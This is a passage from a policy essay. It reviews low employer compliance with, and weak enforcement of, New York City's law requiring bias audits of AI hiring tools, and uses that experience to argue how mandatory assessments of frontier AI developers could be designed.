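Few employers appear to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

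Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and three-quarters of them never reached the department.

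The fines can be substantial because each day of illegal use counts separately. An employer could owe up to $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each later day, or $44,000 for 30 days. Suppose an audit costs $20,000. If the city caught every violator after 30 days, the audit would be cheaper than the fine. If it caught only one in 17, the expected fine would be about $2,600, and an employer that cared only about money would skip the audit.

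New York's experience therefore only partly supports O'Shaughnessy. The law requires little. It covers sex and ethnicity but not age or disability, and an employer can keep using a tool with terrible results as long as it publishes them. Employers who complied had little reason to investigate further. But most employers in the study published nothing, so the more serious problems were that companies could define their own duty and the regulator rarely checked. Voluntary auditing would not have solved either problem, and probably few of the 18 employers would have published their results without the law.

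A duty on frontier developers could avoid these mistakes fairly easily. A government could name the few companies the duty covers, so that none could decide it was exempt, and could bar them from releasing a model without an adequate assessment. Drug companies also have an incentive to do the minimum, but the Food and Drug Administration can reject an inadequate application, whereas New York's officials cannot ban a hiring tool for bad results.

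O'Shaughnessy's point about cooperation is harder to answer, because a law that forces a company to hand over documents still cannot make its engineers volunteer what worries them. The guidelines he wrote with colleagues recommend that audits also examine the incentives inside AI companies, which a checklist of model tests would miss. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so they can judge the quality of each other's work. An evaluator who expected that scrutiny would have a reason to do more than the law requires, even if the audited company did not.
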